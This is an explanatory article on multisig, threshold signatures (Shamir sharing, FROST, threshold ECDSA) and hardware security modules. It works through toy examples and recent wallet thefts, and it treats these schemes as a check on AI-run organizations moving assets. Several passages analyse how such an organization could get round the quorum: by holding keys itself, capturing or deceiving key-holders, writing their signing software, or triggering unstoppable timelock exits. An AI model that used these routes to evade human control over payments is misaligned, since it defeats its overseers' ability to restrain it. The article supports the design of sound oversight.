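# Multi-party key control and threshold signatures as a check on who can move assets

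## How control of an asset is divided among key-holders

Multi-party key control allows an asset to move only when several parties approve. Companies that hold cryptocurrency use it to guard against thieves and dishonest staff. It may also matter for a newer kind of owner, the AI-run organization, in which AI systems make and carry out most decisions and can draw up a payment without human help. One way to stop such an organization from making the payment alone is to give it fewer keys than a payment requires. How well this works depends largely on who holds the other keys.

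### Private keys and signatures

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep matching copies of. For practical purposes, an asset on it belongs to whoever can produce a valid digital signature for the account that holds it. The signer uses a secret number called the private key, and anyone can check the signature using a matching public number called the public key. At the key sizes used in practice, today's computers can't feasibly derive the private key from the public key.

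RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s, shows how a private key and a public key are related. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses it as its worked example. The public key is a pair (N, e), where N is the product of two secret primes p and q. The private key is a number d such that e × d leaves the remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). The signature on a message m is s = m^d mod N, and it is valid if s^e mod N equals m. For example, if p = 3 and q = 11, then N = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20, and the keys can use e = 3 and d = 7. The message 2 then has the signature 2^7 mod 33 = 29, and anyone can confirm that 29^3 mod 33 = 2. Real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits, and the large blockchains mostly use schemes built on elliptic curves, but those schemes also use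 the private key to sign and the public key to verify.

Verifying a signature involves only the message, the signature and the public key, not the signer's identity or the reason for the payment. A signature passes whether it comes from a thief with a stolen key, an honest officer deceived by a forged invoice, or a program running unsupervised. The asset moves in every case, and on most blockchains no institution can reverse the transfer. An AI-run organization therefore needs only the use of a private key to make payments. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, call any single party with access to the key a point of failure for the whole system.

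Dividing control among key-holders is older than blockchains. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), named the principle "separation of privilege". Once different people or organizations hold the two keys to a lock, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the two-person command to fire a nuclear weapon (reprinted in Levchenko, *CSE 127*, 2017, for a university course on computer security). Banks call the same idea joint custody or dual control. According to the FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls* (2015), a chapter of the manual for American bank examiners, if both people guard their keys carefully, "only collusion can bypass" it.

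### Multisig, threshold signatures and hardware modules

A key-holder here is a person, organization or machine that controls one key, or one share of a key, needed to authorize a transfer. A quorum, written t-of-n, is the rule that any t of n key-holders can authorize a transfer and fewer than t cannot. Three mechanisms can implement this rule, and they differ in what an attacker could steal and in what enforces the rule.

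A multisignature wallet, or multisig, uses several complete keys. For example, five key-holders might each generate their own key pair. The wallet's rules, which are stored on the blockchain, would then list the five public keys and require valid signatures from any three of them for a transfer. Anyone can read the rules and can usually see afterwards which keys signed. The organization that owns the wallet cannot quickly waive the signature requirement unless the wallet's code includes a way to do so.

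A threshold signature uses one private key that exists only as key shares. The standard way to split a key, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses a parabola for a 3-of-5 quorum. Let f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x², where c₀ is the private key, the other two coefficients are random, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The five key-holders receive f(1) through f(5), one value each. Any three of these points determine the parabola and therefore f(0), which is the key. Two points are consistent with every possible value of f(0), so two key-holders can learn nothing about the key from their shares alone, however much computing power they have.

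The key-holders also need to sign without first putting the key together, because whoever did so would then have the whole key. RSA allows this too. The toy key 7 can be split into 3, 9 and 15, which add up to 27, or 7 modulo 20. Three holders each sign the message 2 with one share and get 8, 17 and 32. Multiplied together modulo 33, these give 29, the same signature the whole key produces. This scheme needs all three holders, but protocols for real wallets, such as FROST, do the equivalent with any t of n. NIST is still gathering designs in this area, and research teams can submit theirs for public analysis in response to the call by Brandão and Peralta.

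A threshold signature appears on the blockchain as one ordinary signature under one ordinary public key. This keeps transactions small and works on chains with no multisig feature, but it also hides the quorum. An outsider can count the keys in a multisig but cannot tell from the ledger whether the key to a threshold-signature account is split into five shares or held whole. Brandão and colleagues point out that the signers stay anonymous to anyone who verifies the signature, and that some settings favour identifiable signers for the sake of accountability. Oversight of an AI-run organization seems to be one of those settings.

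Control also depends on how the shares were created. In the simplest version, a "dealer" generates the key, splits it and hands out the shares, so the dealer has known the whole key and may have kept a copy. Protocols for distributed key generation avoid this by having the key-holders create their shares jointly, so that the complete key never exists anywhere. A multisig has the same weakness if one administrator generates all the keys on one laptop. If an AI-run organization set up its own wallet and then distributed the keys, no one would have reason to believe that it could no longer sign.

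A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds a key whole, does not export it unencrypted, and signs only for authenticated callers or under set rules. It divides control only if its operators configure it to, for example by having it sign only after two officers present their credentials, or only after the request passes a policy check, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted recipients. The protection then depends on the hardware and on the people who can change the configuration.

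| | Multisig | Threshold signature | HSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exists | Several complete keys | One key, only in shares | One complete key in one device |
| What makes the rule bind | The blockchain's rules | The mathematics of the shares | The hardware and its operators |
| What the ledger shows | The quorum, and usually who signed | One ordinary signature | One ordinary signature |
| A way round the quorum | A flaw or an exception in the wallet's code | A copy of the whole key from the setup | An administrator who changes the rules |

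Threshold signing and hardware security modules (HSMs) are easy to combine. IPTF, the Ethereum Foundation's task force on institutional privacy, describes a custody design, last reviewed in April 2026, in which each signing machine keeps its key share inside an HSM or a similar protected environment. IPTF also advises against threshold signing where a single HSM already addresses the threat, because joint signing takes several rounds of messages between machines and costs more to run. That advice is sensible for an institution worried about outside thieves, but it does not apply to an AI-run organization that administers its own HSM, because there the operator is the party that must be restrained.

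### What a quorum promises

A threshold scheme guarantees only that fewer than t key-holders cannot sign. According to Brandão and Peralta, it stays secure as long as the number of corrupted parties does not exceed the corruption threshold. Above that threshold, there is no guarantee. In a 3-of-5 quorum, three key-holders can produce a valid authorization whether they have studied and approved the payment, agreed to split the proceeds, or all read the same false message. The authorization is also valid if one party controls all three keys.

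The first of these failures is collusion, a knowing agreement among enough key-holders to authorize a transfer that they should refuse. Capture is broader and means bringing a key-holder under another party's influence, whether by deception, payment, pressure, dependence or replacement. The key-holder need not know about it. The bank examiners' remark that only collusion can defeat two well-guarded keys omits capture. Saltzer and Schroeder did consider deception, but their claim that no single deception is enough holds only if each deception reaches just one key-holder. If the same false message reaches both, the second key adds little protection.

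A common-cause failure is a single event that compromises several key-holders at once, so that having more of them gives no protection. The cause may be a flaw in wallet software that all of them run, an administrator with access to all their machines, or an employer who can dismiss them all. The 2019 NIST report raises the questions of who decides which parties take part in a threshold scheme and whether the parties can verify one another's identity. The cryptography does not settle either question, because it checks only that enough keys were used, not whether they belong to different people.

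IPTF's example shows how hard the line is to draw. A bank keeps a tokenized bond under a 2-of-3 quorum of its compliance, operations and treasury departments. The operations desk requests a transfer, a policy engine checks the recipient and the amount, compliance approves, and two machines jointly sign. This gives the bank real protection against a rogue trader. But the three departments share a board and probably a computer network, and every request passes through one policy engine. IPTF itself lists that engine as a risk, since it can release signatures that break the bank's rules if it is compromised or misconfigured. If the three departments were instead three AI agents built on one model, an input that misled one could well mislead the others. And if the organization's central system wrote their instructions, their separate approvals would reflect a single decision.

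Key-holders can refresh their shares to limit attacks in which a thief collects shares over time. They draw a new random parabola with the same value at zero and replace the old points with new ones, which leaves the public key unchanged. A thief who stole one share before the refresh and another after it has points on two different curves, which can't be combined, provided the key-holders erased the old shares. In a multisig, replacing a key requires changing the wallet's list of keys or moving the asset to a new wallet. Refreshing protects only against stolen data, because an attacker who has captured a key-holder also gets that key-holder's new share.

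### Five key-holders in numbers

Some arithmetic shows how much rests on independence. All the figures that follow are illustrations, and none is a measurement. Suppose that over a year an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each of five key-holders, and that success against one makes success against another no more likely. The attacker needs three. The probability of getting three or more is

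10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. A single key would fall with probability 5%, so the quorum cuts the risk by a factor of more than forty.

If there is also a 2% chance of an event that compromises all five at once, the total rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 2.1%, some 18 times higher than before. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared event. The next table repeats the calculation for every possible threshold, and its last column gives the chance that enough key-holders are available to sign when each is reachable 90% of the time.

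| Quorum | Compromise, independent key-holders | Compromise, with a 2% common cause | Quorum available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 22.6% | 24.2% | 99.999% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 99.95% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 91.9% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 59.0% |

Raising the threshold from 3-of-5 to 5-of-5 makes independent compromise thousands of times less likely, but when a common cause can also compromise the key-holders, it lowers the total risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point. It also leaves the owners unable to move the asset four times out of ten. Halving the probability of a common cause to 1%, while keeping the 3-of-5 threshold, lowers the total risk to 1.1%. On these assumptions, spending money on making key-holders more different from one another would reduce the risk far more than spending it on requiring more signatures.

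Brandão and colleagues warn that a higher threshold does not automatically mean higher security, and that a low threshold can even be less secure than no quorum, because each extra share gives attackers another target. For example, if each key-holder independently has a 15% chance of being compromised, a 2-of-5 quorum has a 16.5% chance, slightly higher than that of a single key-holder.

The strength of this check also depends on how many keys the restrained party already holds. Suppose an AI-run organization has an independent 5% chance of winning over each outside key-holder. If it holds none of the five keys, it must win over three outsiders, and its chance is the 0.12% above. If it holds one key, it needs two of the other four, and the chance rises to 1.4%. If it holds two, it needs any one of the remaining three, and the chance is 14%. Each key the organization keeps makes the check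 roughly ten times weaker, although the wallet still appears as "3-of-5" to anyone who inspects it.

These calculations assume that key-holders are compromised at random and independently of one another. But an attacker can start with the most careless key-holder, learn from a failure and try the next one differently. Successful deceptions are also unlikely to be independent, since a story that convinces one treasurer has a fair chance of convincing another who has the same training and reads the same reports. The 0.12% figure is therefore closer to a best case than to an estimate.

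A 3-of-5 scheme can still sign when two key-holders are missing. If each key-holder is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others, a quorum is available about 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a single key-holder. Adding a 1% chance of an outage that takes all five offline would roughly double the failure rate, from 0.9% to 1.8%. Any three of the five can freeze the asset by refusing to sign. Outside key-holders need this power over an AI-run organization, but they can also abuse it.

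IPTF regards such a refusal by a custody operator as the main remaining risk of its design, and asks for an exit that does not need the operator's signature. The exit typically uses a timelock, which enforces a delay between authorizing an action and executing it. This makes sense for a customer who fears a dishonest custodian. It needs more care for an AI-run organization, because if the organization can start the exit by itself and nobody can cancel it during the delay, the quorum can delay a payment but cannot stop it.

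## Threshold signatures: FROST and the Chainflip theft

A threshold signature lets a quorum sign even though the whole key exists nowhere, so there is no complete key to steal. In November 2026 a thief still emptied two vaults at Chainflip, an exchange that swaps assets between blockchains and divides its signing keys among up to 150 operators. The weak point was the software the operators shared. The mathematics is simple enough to follow with small numbers.

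### Splitting a secret

For a 2-of-3 quorum, the parabola in Adi Shamir's secret sharing becomes a straight line, which two points fix and one point leaves free to tilt. The dealer picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each key-holder one other point on it. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. With the secret 7 and a random slope of 3, the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, and the shares are

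f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 → 2, f(3) = 16 → 5.

To recover the secret, holders 1 and 3 multiply each share by a weight and add the results. The weights depend only on which holders take part. Holder i's weight, λᵢ, is the product of j/(j − i) over every other participant j, so λ₁ = 3/2 and λ₃ = −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12 leaves the remainder 1. That makes λ₁ = 18 → 7 and λ₃ = −6 → 5, and

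7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 = 8 × 11 + 7.

Holders 1 and 2 would use the weights 2 and 10 and also arrive at 7.

From their own share, holder 1 knows only that the line passes through the point (1, 10). A secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 9, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, holder 1's share makes no secret more likely than any other.

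### Making a key that nobody has seen

Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published FROST (Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold signatures) in 2020. It requires neither a dealer who knows the whole key nor anyone to reassemble the shares. *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2022) was a draft of the specification that the Internet Research Task Force issued in 2024 as RFC 9591. The RFC specifies how the holders sign but not a distributed method for creating the key, so each wallet developer has to choose one.

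A public key needs an operation that is easy to perform and hard to reverse. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve, but this example uses powers of 2 modulo 23. These powers repeat every eleven steps, so the exponents follow arithmetic modulo 11. The private key 7 has the public key Y = 2⁷ = 128 ≡ 13 (mod 23). Anyone can work back from 13 to 7 here because the numbers are much smaller than those in real systems.

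Chainflip's *FROST Signature Scheme*, a page of its technical documentation, describes key generation without a dealer. Every holder acts as a dealer for a random secret of its own, and the key is the sum of all those secrets. In the toy example, three holders might do the following:

| | Holder 1 deals | Holder 2 deals | Holder 3 deals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret line | 2 + 5x | 4 + x | 1 + 8x | 7 + 3x |
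| Value sent to holder 1 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Value sent to holder 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Value sent to holder 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Public part | 2² = 4 | 2⁴ = 16 | 2¹ = 2 | 13 (product) |

Each holder adds up the values in its row and gets the same share as before. Anyone can multiply the public parts to get the public key, 13. No one has computed 7, because that would require all three constants, 2, 4 and 1, and each holder knows only its own.

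A dishonest holder could send out values that don't lie on a line. To prevent this, each holder also publishes 2 raised to the power of its slope. Holder 1 publishes 4 and 2⁵ → 9. Holder 3, who received 6 from holder 1, can check that 2⁶ → 18 equals 4 × 9³ → 18, without learning holder 1's line. In Chainflip's version, a holder who receives a bad value can challenge the sender to reveal it to everyone. The holders also compare the messages they received, in case someone sent different messages to different holders, and they make a trial signature before any money goes to the new key.

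While reviewing Chainflip's code in 2023, the security firm Trail of Bits found a weakness that turned out to affect several implementations of FROST and other schemes. Its *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) explains that one malicious participant could secretly raise the threshold. In the toy example, holder 3 could deal the curve 1 + 8x + 4x² instead of a line. The shares would become 3, 7 and 8, and holders 1 and 3 would combine theirs into 7 × 3 + 5 × 8 = 61 → 6, which is the wrong key. Their signatures would fail, and a vault funded in the meantime would need all three holders. A trial signature by all three would still succeed, so it would not reveal the higher threshold. Counting the published values, the step these implementations omitted, would reveal it, since a line has two and a parabola has three. The flaw allowed sabotage rather than theft, but a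 quorum of outside key-holders can't help the owner of the money if its signatures fail.

### Signing in two rounds

FROST produces Schnorr signatures. A lone Schnorr signer with private key s picks a random one-time secret k, called a nonce, and publishes R = 2ᵏ. The signer then computes a challenge c, which is a hash (a scrambled digest that changes unpredictably with any change in the input) of R, the public key Y and the message. The signature is R together with z = k + c·s. Anyone can check it by testing whether

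2ᶻ = R × Yᶜ.

The test works because 2 to the power k + c·s equals 2ᵏ times (2ˢ)ᶜ. The formula for z only adds k to the product of s and the public number c, so several people can each compute a piece of z and add up the pieces.

In the first round of FROST, each signer picks two nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, and publishes the commitments Dᵢ and Eᵢ, which are 2 raised to those powers. In the second round, each signer receives the message and everyone's commitments and computes a binding factor ρᵢ, a hash of the signer's number, the message and the list of commitments. All the signers then compute the same R, by multiplying together Dᵢ × Eᵢ^ρᵢ for every signer, and the same challenge c. Finally, each signer returns a signature share:

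zᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ·ρᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c

The table continues the example with holders 1 and 3 as signers. It uses invented values for ρᵢ and c because a real hash would give very large numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Holder 1 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sᵢ | Key share | 10 | 5 |
| λᵢ | Shamir weight for this pair | 7 | 5 |
| dᵢ, eᵢ | Secret one-time nonces | 4, 2 | 6, 3 |
| Dᵢ, Eᵢ | Published commitments | 16, 4 | 18, 8 |
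| ρᵢ | Binding factor | 2 | 6 |
| c | Challenge, the same for both | 4 | 4 |
| zᵢ | Signature share | 2 | 3 |

Holder 1 computes 4 + 2 × 2 + 7 × 10 × 4 = 288 → 2, and holder 3 computes 6 + 3 × 6 + 5 × 5 × 4 = 124 → 3. The commitments multiply to R = 16 × 4² × 18 × 8⁶ → 12. The signature is R = 12 and z = 2 + 3 = 5. Anyone can verify it by checking that the two sides match: 2⁵ → 9 and 12 × 13⁴ → 9.

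The private key 7 never appears in this exchange. Neither holder sends a share or a nonce, and the shares 10 and 5 cannot be worked out from 2 and 3 alone, because the unknown nonces mask them. A single signer with the key 7 and the nonce 10 would have computed the same signature, 10 + 4 × 7 = 38 → 5.

The second nonce and the binding factor guard against an attacker who opens many signing sessions at once. If each signer used only one nonce, a dishonest signer could choose its commitments after seeing everyone else's and then combine the honest signers' answers into a signature on a message those signers never saw. The binding factor ties each answer to one message and one set of commitments. Signers must never use a nonce twice, because two signatures with the same nonce and different challenges let anyone solve for the key.

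Nothing in FROST examines the payment itself. Each holder's machine signs whatever message reaches it unless the wallet's own software decides otherwise.

### Replacing the shares

A regular, or "proactive", refresh replaces the shares but keeps the key. Each holder deals out values from a random line through zero, and everyone adds the values they receive to their old share. In the toy example, suppose the lines add up to 5x. The shared line changes from 7 + 3x to 7 + 8x, and the shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9. Holders 1 and 3 can still recover the secret, because 7 × 4 + 5 × 9 = 73 → 7. A thief with holder 1's old share and holder 3's new one gets 7 × 10 + 5 × 9 = 115 → 5 instead of 7.

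The old shares still work, though. If holder 3's old share, 5, remains in a forgotten backup, a thief who has holder 1's old share needs only that backup to compute the key. Everyone must delete their old shares, but no one can prove to the others that no copy remains.

Resharing goes further and passes the same key to a new group. Holders 1 and 3 first multiply their original shares by their weights, giving 7 × 10 → 4 and 5 × 5 → 3, which add up to 7. Each then splits its own number among the new holders along a fresh line, and each new holder adds up the pieces it receives. The new group can now sign, and again nobody has seen the key. Chainflip's *Bitcoin Vault Design*, another page of the documentation, describes a "handover" of this kind from outgoing to incoming operators.

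Chainflip needs the handover because each coin on Bitcoin is locked to a key, and no one can change the lock without spending the coin. On Ethereum, the vault is a program that stores the public key it will accept, so the network can replace that key with a single instruction. Bitcoin customers may also keep sending money to an old address. Someone must therefore still be able to sign with the old key, and the handover gives the new operators that ability. A thief who already knows the old key can also keep spending the coins locked to it.

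Resharing is also difficult to program correctly. In February 2026 Trail of Bits reviewed Charon, a DV Labs program that groups of machines use to create shared keys. The review, *DV Labs Charon Pedersen DKG* (2026), lists nine issues, six of medium severity. One issue was that replacing the whole group at once produced invalid shares, and another was a missing check on the threshold.

### Threshold ECDSA and the BitForge flaws

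Ordinary Ethereum accounts and most older Bitcoin addresses don't accept Schnorr signatures. They use ECDSA, an older scheme whose equation is harder to divide. An ECDSA signature has the form

s = k⁻¹ × (h + r·x),

where x is the private key, k is the nonce, h is the hash of the message and r is a public number that comes from the nonce. The formula divides by one secret and multiplies the result by another. If two holders have split both secrets into sums, k₁ + k₂ and x₁ + x₂, then any product of the two contains terms such as k₁·x₂, in which each holder knows only one factor. They can't compute these terms by adding up separate results.

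Protocols for threshold ECDSA convert each such product into a sum. In GG18 and GG20, which Rosario Gennaro and Steven Goldfeder published in 2018 and 2020, holder 1 encrypts k₁ with the Paillier system, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Holder 2 multiplies the encrypted number by x₂, adds a random mask and sends the result back. Suppose k₁ = 3, x₂ = 5 and the mask is 4, with all results reduced modulo 11. Holder 1 decrypts 3 × 5 + 4 = 19, which reduces to 8, and holder 2 keeps −4, which reduces to 7. These add up to 15, which reduces to 4, as does 3 × 5. Neither holder has learned the other's number. Every pair of signers must do this, and each signer must prove that the encrypted numbers are of the permitted size.

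The extra work limits the size of the quorum. Chainflip says it chose FROST for this reason, and expected it to produce about one signature per second with 100 of 150 operators. According to its documentation, THORChain, a rival exchange, used GG20 with around 36 participants per key and at times let individual operators hold customers' funds on their own keys to save time. Chainflip could use Schnorr signatures on Bitcoin because Bitcoin added support for them in November 2021, and on Ethereum because a vault program can check them itself.

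The extra steps also give an attacker more to exploit. In August 2023 Fireblocks, which sells custody software, disclosed a set of flaws in threshold ECDSA wallets under the name BitForge. In GG18 and GG20, one malicious key-holder could supply a badly formed Paillier key, and the other holders lacked a check that would have exposed it. Each joint signature then leaked some information about their shares, until the attacker could compute the whole private key. This took from as few as 16 signatures to about a million, depending on the wallet's settings. The flaw in Lindell17, a two-party protocol that Yehuda Lindell published in 2017, was in how wallets used it. His security proof holds only if the honest party stops after a signing attempt fails, and the vulnerable wallets carried on. An attacker could therefore learn one bit of the key from whether each attempt failed, and the whole key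 from 256 attempts.

These flaws meant that a patient attacker needed to control only one key holder, whatever the quorum. The fix for GG18 and GG20 required each holder to prove that its Paillier key has no small factors, using a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't reveal the factors themselves. Wallets that used Lindell17 had to stop signing after a failed attempt or demand proof that the other party had followed the protocol.

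Nearly three years later, THORChain lost a vault to an attack of the same kind. *One bad node* (Peterson, 2026) puts the May 2026 loss at about $10.7 million across at least nine blockchains and reports that the network had never adopted the available fixes. According to THORChain's own account, one operator joined with an unsound key that looked normal from outside, and fragments of the other operators' shares leaked until the attacker could rebuild the whole private key. The network halted trading and outgoing payments within eight minutes. THORChain had wanted for some time to replace GG20 with DKLS, a newer protocol, and in November 2025 it had hired Silence Labs to add a feature to identify which participant caused a signing attempt to fail. DKLS uses oblivious transfer instead of Paillier encryption. In oblivious transfer, a receiver picks one of two messages and the sender does not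 learn which. Trail of Bits reviewed one of the first production versions of DKLS in October 2023, so the alternative was already known.

The United States still has no official standard specifying which threshold signing protocol a wallet developer should use. Brandão and Peralta's 2026 call for NIST covers threshold versions of signature schemes that NIST already specifies, including ECDSA and EdDSA (a Schnorr-type scheme), but it does not choose among protocols. RFC 9591 is also only informational. A company that installs threshold signing today must judge for itself whether its supplier has chosen a sound protocol and kept up with fixes.

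### The Chainflip theft

On 21 November 2026, someone took 133.3 bitcoins from Chainflip's Bitcoin vault, and 520 ether and about $4 million in dollar-pegged tokens from its Ethereum vault. According to Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026), the stolen assets were worth about $12.6 million and were effectively everything the vaults held. The signatures on the transfers were valid, but Chainflip's network had never requested them.

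The attacker had begun a day earlier by registering as a validator, Chainflip's word for an operator who can hold key shares. Registration required a deposit of 20,500 FLIP (the exchange's own token), worth roughly $10,000 before the theft. The new account never joined the active group, so it never received a share. But the active validators' machines accepted its connections, because a candidate has to communicate with them before it can join. Chainflip's investigation indicates that the attacker exploited a memory-safety flaw in a networking library that the validator software used, then ran code on the validators' machines and copied their key shares. Chainflip was still investigating when it published the report and had not fully confirmed every step.

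According to Chainflip's documentation, the scheme is FROST and the threshold is 100 of 150. If both vaults used that threshold, the attacker must have obtained at least 100 shares of each key. The first theft came less than 20 hours after validators began to accept the account's connections, so the attacker is unlikely to have had time to bribe or trick 100 operators one by one. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, an analysis published five days after the theft, argues that the attacker did not need to compromise validators, only to extract shares from machines within reach. In cryptographic terms these are the same, because a threshold scheme counts a holder as corrupted once an attacker knows the holder's share, even if the holder is honest.

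Outside evidence supports the claim that the attacker signed without the network. Every withdrawal from the Ethereum vault carries a serial number, which normally rises by one and had reached about 315,000. The theft carried a 39-digit number, and the vault still released the funds. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reports that Bitquery, a company that analyses blockchain data, found no other break in the sequence among 299,677 signatures since 2023.

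The same article reports that Chainflip changed its keys every three days, most recently on the evening of 18 November. The attacker connected, collected the shares and used them between two changes, about 15 hours before the next was due. Changing keys frequently protects against a thief who needs weeks to move between machines. Here the same method worked on every machine, so even a daily change might have come too late.

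The rest of the day went as follows, according to Chainflip and, for the events after 08:31, Onchain Diary.

| Time (UTC) | Event on 21 November |
|---|---|
| 06:41 | The attacker takes 122.9 bitcoins |
| 06:49 | An automated warning appears in an internal channel |
| 07:10 | The attacker empties the Ethereum vault |
| 07:41 | A team member raises the alarm |
| 08:10 | Chainflip's governance proposes an emergency key change |
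| 08:21 | The new keys become active |
| 08:31 | All swaps, deposits and withdrawals have stopped |
| 08:53 | The Ethereum vault switches to the new key |
| 10:00 | A separate multisig suspends the Ethereum vault |
| 11:24 | The attacker takes another 10.5 bitcoins |

The monitor that issued the warning at 06:49 was still on trial and had raised false alarms before, so Chainflip had not yet connected it to the emergency system. Onchain Diary considers the 52 minutes before anyone reacted the most expensive part of the incident, but the times suggest that the delay caused a more limited loss. Bitcoins worth about $7.1 million had gone before the warning appeared. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault 22 minutes after the warning, and the emergency key change later took 43 minutes from proposal to effect on Ethereum. Only the multisig that could suspend the vault might have stopped this in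 time, and only if its key-holders were awake and ready. It was useful because it did not depend on the stolen shares.

The last theft, of 10.5 bitcoins, came three hours after Chainflip had activated its new keys. The Block's *Chainflip's losses climb to $12 million after protocol discloses 122.9 BTC theft* (2026) interpreted the transfer at the time as a rescue by Chainflip itself, but Chainflip's report lists it among the thefts, and Onchain Diary attributes it to the same stolen key. The coins were at an older vault address, and changing the network's keys did not change the key that controlled them. Once a thief has t shares of a Bitcoin key, the only remedy is to move the coins to a different key before the thief does.

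Chainflip told the attacker in a public message that it had found and fixed the flaw, and offered to let the attacker keep 10% of the money if they returned the rest. The fix protects the next set of shares but leaves a larger weakness. As long as every validator runs the same program, one flaw could expose a quorum.

### One program on many machines

Chainflip's 150 validators counted as 150 separate key-holders in the mathematics, but they ran common software, so they were close to a single key-holder for an attacker who could exploit a flaw in it. This kind of common-cause failure dominated the calculation for five key-holders in the previous section.

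A bug in shared software can also make honest key holders approve the wrong transactions. Chainflip had already lost about $736,000 in September 2026, when its software misread the notes attached to payments on the Tron blockchain and processed six withdrawals twice. Nobody needed to steal a key share, because the validators were all running the faulty software and presumably signed the duplicates themselves.

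Multisig wallets are exposed to this as well. Coldcard, a device made by Coinkite, creates and stores Bitcoin keys. BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin Hack bei Coldcard* reports that from March 2021 to July 2026 the devices drew their random numbers from software instead of the intended hardware generator. Coinkite estimates that some keys had only about 40 bits of randomness, or roughly a trillion possibilities, instead of the intended 128 bits. Thieves took about 1,779 bitcoins, worth some $114 million. At least 15 reviews had missed the fault because they checked that the correct code was present but not that the device used it. The same fault weakened the keys of unrelated owners, and it would have weakened all three keys in a 2-of-3 multisig that used three affected Coldcards. Once a payment had revealed the public keys, finding two of the private keys would have taken only about twice the work of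 finding one.

Storage can link key-holders in the same way. RadFi, a Bitcoin trading service, uses FROST with a 3-of-5 quorum, and RadFi's *FROST Multisig* says it manages the signers' keys in AWS Secrets Manager, an Amazon cloud service. If all five signers use a single Amazon account, its administrator may be able to reach a quorum of keys. If each signer had a separate account with its own administrator, all five would still depend on Amazon, but an attacker would need to break into three accounts separately or find a much deeper fault in Amazon's service.

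The supplier of the software is in a similar position. On 30 November 2026 the validators of Cosmos Hub, a blockchain, stopped the network to repair a security flaw. They hold no shares of a common vault key, but restarting the network also requires a quorum, 67% of the voting power. Altcoinlog's *Cosmos Hub restarts after 12-hour halt for binary-only security patch* (2026) reports that the developers released the repair as a finished program without its source code, so that attackers could not study it and find the flaw. Less than nine hours later, validators with more than 90% of the voting power were back online. This was a sensible way to handle an emergency, and it worked, but it required nearly all the validators to trust one team and install a program whose source code they could not read. The developers' checksum could show only that a validator had the file they had released, not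 that the file was safe. If the holders of a vault key installed updates in the same way, whoever publishes the updates could collect a quorum of shares.

This is a serious problem for a quorum meant to restrain an AI-run organization. If the organization writes or updates the signing program for its outside key-holders, it may not need to persuade any of them. It might also find a flaw that the supplier missed. Yellow's *Ledger CTO Flags MPC Risk After THORChain's $10.8M Vault Hit* reports that Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, warned after the theft that AI-assisted searches for flaws may be making validators easier to break into. Ledger sells a competing product, so he has some interest in the point. The first Coldcard thefts came two days after the release of Kimi K3, a powerful open model. Coinkite, which makes Coldcard, calls AI-assisted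 discovery plausible in that case but does not claim to know.

Using different programs would help if no single program ran on too many of Chainflip's 150 machines. A flaw that leaks shares would allow theft of the funds if the program ran on 100 machines. A flaw that crashes machines would stop all payments if the program ran on 51, because only 99 holders would remain and signing takes 100. Three programs with 50 operators each would prevent both outcomes if any one program had either kind of flaw. Two programs with 75 each would prevent the theft but not the stoppage. Few projects have the resources to write and maintain three programs, and separate teams often use the same libraries or repeat the same mistakes. The threshold-raising flaw that Trail of Bits found was present in several implementations.

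Operators can also keep their key shares off the networked machine. Chainflip's validators stored key shares where code running on that machine could read them. If each share had been in a separate device that does not export it, the attacker could not have copied a hundred shares and signed elsewhere. An attacker who controlled the machines connected to those devices could still have sent them signing requests, so the devices would also have needed rules for which requests to reject.

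## Hardware modules as co-signers: the Liquid Network

The Chainflip thief could copy key shares because the validators kept them on networked machines. Ten years earlier, engineers at the software company Blockstream had warned in *Strong Federations* (Dilley, Poelstra and colleagues, 2016) that a flaw in a server's networking code could give an attacker control of the server and then any keys on it. They proposed putting each key in its own hardware security module (HSM), and they did this in the Liquid Network. Fifteen companies hold Liquid's keys in these modules, which also check where a payment is going before they sign. In September 2026 an attacker withdrew about 95% of Liquid's bitcoin, although every module worked as its makers intended.

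### Inside the module

An HSM is a small computer in a sealed case, with its own processor, memory and source of random numbers. It generates private keys internally. Software outside the case can request a signature with a given key but receives only the signature. For backup, the module can encrypt the key so that only another approved module can read it, or the owner can forbid export and accept that the key will be lost with the device. Sensors watch for drilling, an open case or an abnormal temperature or voltage, and the module erases its keys if they detect an attack. Liquid's design relies on this response even though enough erased keys would freeze the network.

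Modules also separate roles. Typically, a security officer sets the rules and an operator signs, and neither can do the other's job. This separation achieves little if one employee has both passwords, so many modules can require M of N smartcards or tokens for an important role. Each card holds a share of a secret, often split by Shamir's method. When enough cardholders insert their cards and enter their PINs, the module reassembles the secret and unlocks.

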